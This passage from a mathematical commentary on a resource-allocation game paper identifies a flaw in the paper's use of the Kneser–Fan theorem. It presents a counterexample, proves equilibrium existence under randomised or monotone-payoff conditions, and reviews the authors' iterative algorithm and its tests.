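which is largest at $s=0$ or $s=1$, where it is $1-q$ or $q$. The minimiser does best with $q = \tfrac12$, and the min-max value is $\tfrac12$. The payoffs are continuous, but the values differ, so there is no equilibrium with a fixed allocation.

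### Where the proof goes wrong

The published proof uses the Kneser–Fan theorem, which requires the payoff to be concavelike in the maximiser's strategy and convexlike in the minimiser's. Convexlike means that, for any two strategies of the minimiser and any weights, some single strategy of the minimiser gives the maximiser at most the weighted average of the two payoffs against every maximiser strategy.

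To apply the theorem, Afiouni and colleagues let the maximiser choose a target $\lambda$ along with an allocation. The payoff is $\lambda$ if every battlefield's expected payoff is at least $\lambda$, and minus infinity otherwise. They fix one strategy of the maximiser and consider two strategies of the minimiser. If both let the maximiser reach the target, they take the average of the two, and if one prevents this, they take that one. Their choice therefore depends on the maximiser's strategy, but the definition in their paper requires a single choice that works for every strategy of the maximiser. They state this requirement correctly in a later passage on two-sided games.

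The small game shows that the step cannot be repaired as it stands. Suppose Left and Right have equal weights and the target is $\tfrac12$. If $s=1$, Left yields 1 and Right yields 0, so Right's payoff falls below the target and the weighted average is minus infinity. The single strategy's payoff must therefore fall below the target too, which requires playing Left with probability below $\tfrac12$. If $s=0$, the roles are reversed and the same strategy must play Right with probability below $\tfrac12$, so no strategy meets both conditions.

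### Two ways to restore the result

One remedy is to let the maximiser randomise over allocations. In the small game, choosing $s=0$ and $s=1$ with equal probability gives the maximiser an expected payoff of $\tfrac12$ against either action, and the minimiser can limit the maximiser to $\tfrac12$ by playing both actions with equal probability. Randomising gives an equilibrium in every one-sided game with continuous payoffs. If the minimiser again chooses a battlefield and an action there, Glicksberg's theorem guarantees an equilibrium, as it does under the sum objective, and that equilibrium carries over to the original game as it does with indivisible soldiers.

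The other remedy keeps allocations fixed but assumes that more soldiers on a battlefield never hurt the maximiser, whatever actions the players choose there. The proof is short. Let $v_i(s)$ be the value of battlefield $i$'s game when the maximiser has $s$ units there. Afiouni and colleagues show that an allocation guarantees the smallest of these values, so the max-min value is

$$V = \max_{\sigma} \min_i v_i(\sigma_i),$$

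where $\sigma$ ranges over the maximiser's allocations. Each $v_i$ is continuous and never falls as $s$ grows. Leave out any battlefield that is worth more than $V$ even with no soldiers. On each of the others, let $t_i$ be the largest force, up to the maximiser's total, for which $v_i(t_i) \le V$.

These thresholds add up to at least the maximiser's total force. Otherwise the maximiser could send slightly more than $t_i$ to each of these battlefields and guarantee more than $V$, which is impossible. So every allocation leaves some battlefield with no more than its threshold.

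The minimiser can play on each battlefield the strategy that would be optimal if the maximiser had exactly $t_i$ units there. This strategy limits the maximiser to $V$ on that battlefield with $t_i$ units or fewer, because having fewer soldiers never raises the payoff. Since some battlefield is always at or below its threshold, the smallest payoff is at most $V$. The min-max value therefore equals the max-min value, both are attained by strategies, and an equilibrium exists.

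Both games without an equilibrium break this assumption. In the game with jumps, sending a full unit to the first battlefield destroys the payoff from Top. In the small game, adding soldiers lowers the payoff against Right.

Randomising can still help under this assumption. If two battlefields each pay the square of the force there, a maximiser with 2 units earns 1 on each by splitting them evenly, but an expected 2 on each by tossing a coin between $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$. An equilibrium in fixed allocations is therefore an equilibrium only if players cannot randomise over them.

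### Finding the best fixed allocation

Payoffs proportional to force avoid this complication. Afiouni and colleagues show that a one-sided game then has an equilibrium with a fixed allocation, which a linear program can find, so randomising the allocation again gives no advantage. The proof multiplies the maximiser's force by the maximiser's action probabilities, as under the sum objective, and the minimiser's weight on each battlefield by the minimiser's action probabilities, as with indivisible soldiers.

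The maximiser spreads its force out under the worst-battlefield objective but concentrates it under the sum objective. Suppose it has 3 units, and the two battlefields yield 2 and 1 per unit. To maximise the sum, it sends all 3 units to the first battlefield, for a total of 6. To maximise the worst battlefield's yield, it sends 1 unit to the first and 2 to the second, so that both yield 2. These amounts are the thresholds $t_i$, and any other allocation leaves one battlefield below its threshold.

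For other payoffs, Afiouni and colleagues use an iterative algorithm to find the best fixed allocation. At each step, it solves the game on every battlefield, moves some force towards the one with the lowest value, and adjusts the result to fit the budget. They prove that the algorithm converges if payoffs increase with the number of soldiers and there is a limit on how fast payoffs can change. So the convergence result covers only games in which the existence claim is true.

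The algorithm was tested on random games with 20 units, five battlefields and 20 to 40 actions per player, where payoffs grew linearly or quadratically with force. It was also tested on a security game with 10 units and three battlefields, based on scenarios for protecting an urban area, where payoffs grew logarithmically with force. All these payoffs increase with force, so the false theorem does not undermine the tests. In the random games, the runs soon levelled off close to one another. The results were scaled by the highest value that any run reached, so they show that the algorithm settles down but not how close it comes to the true optimum.
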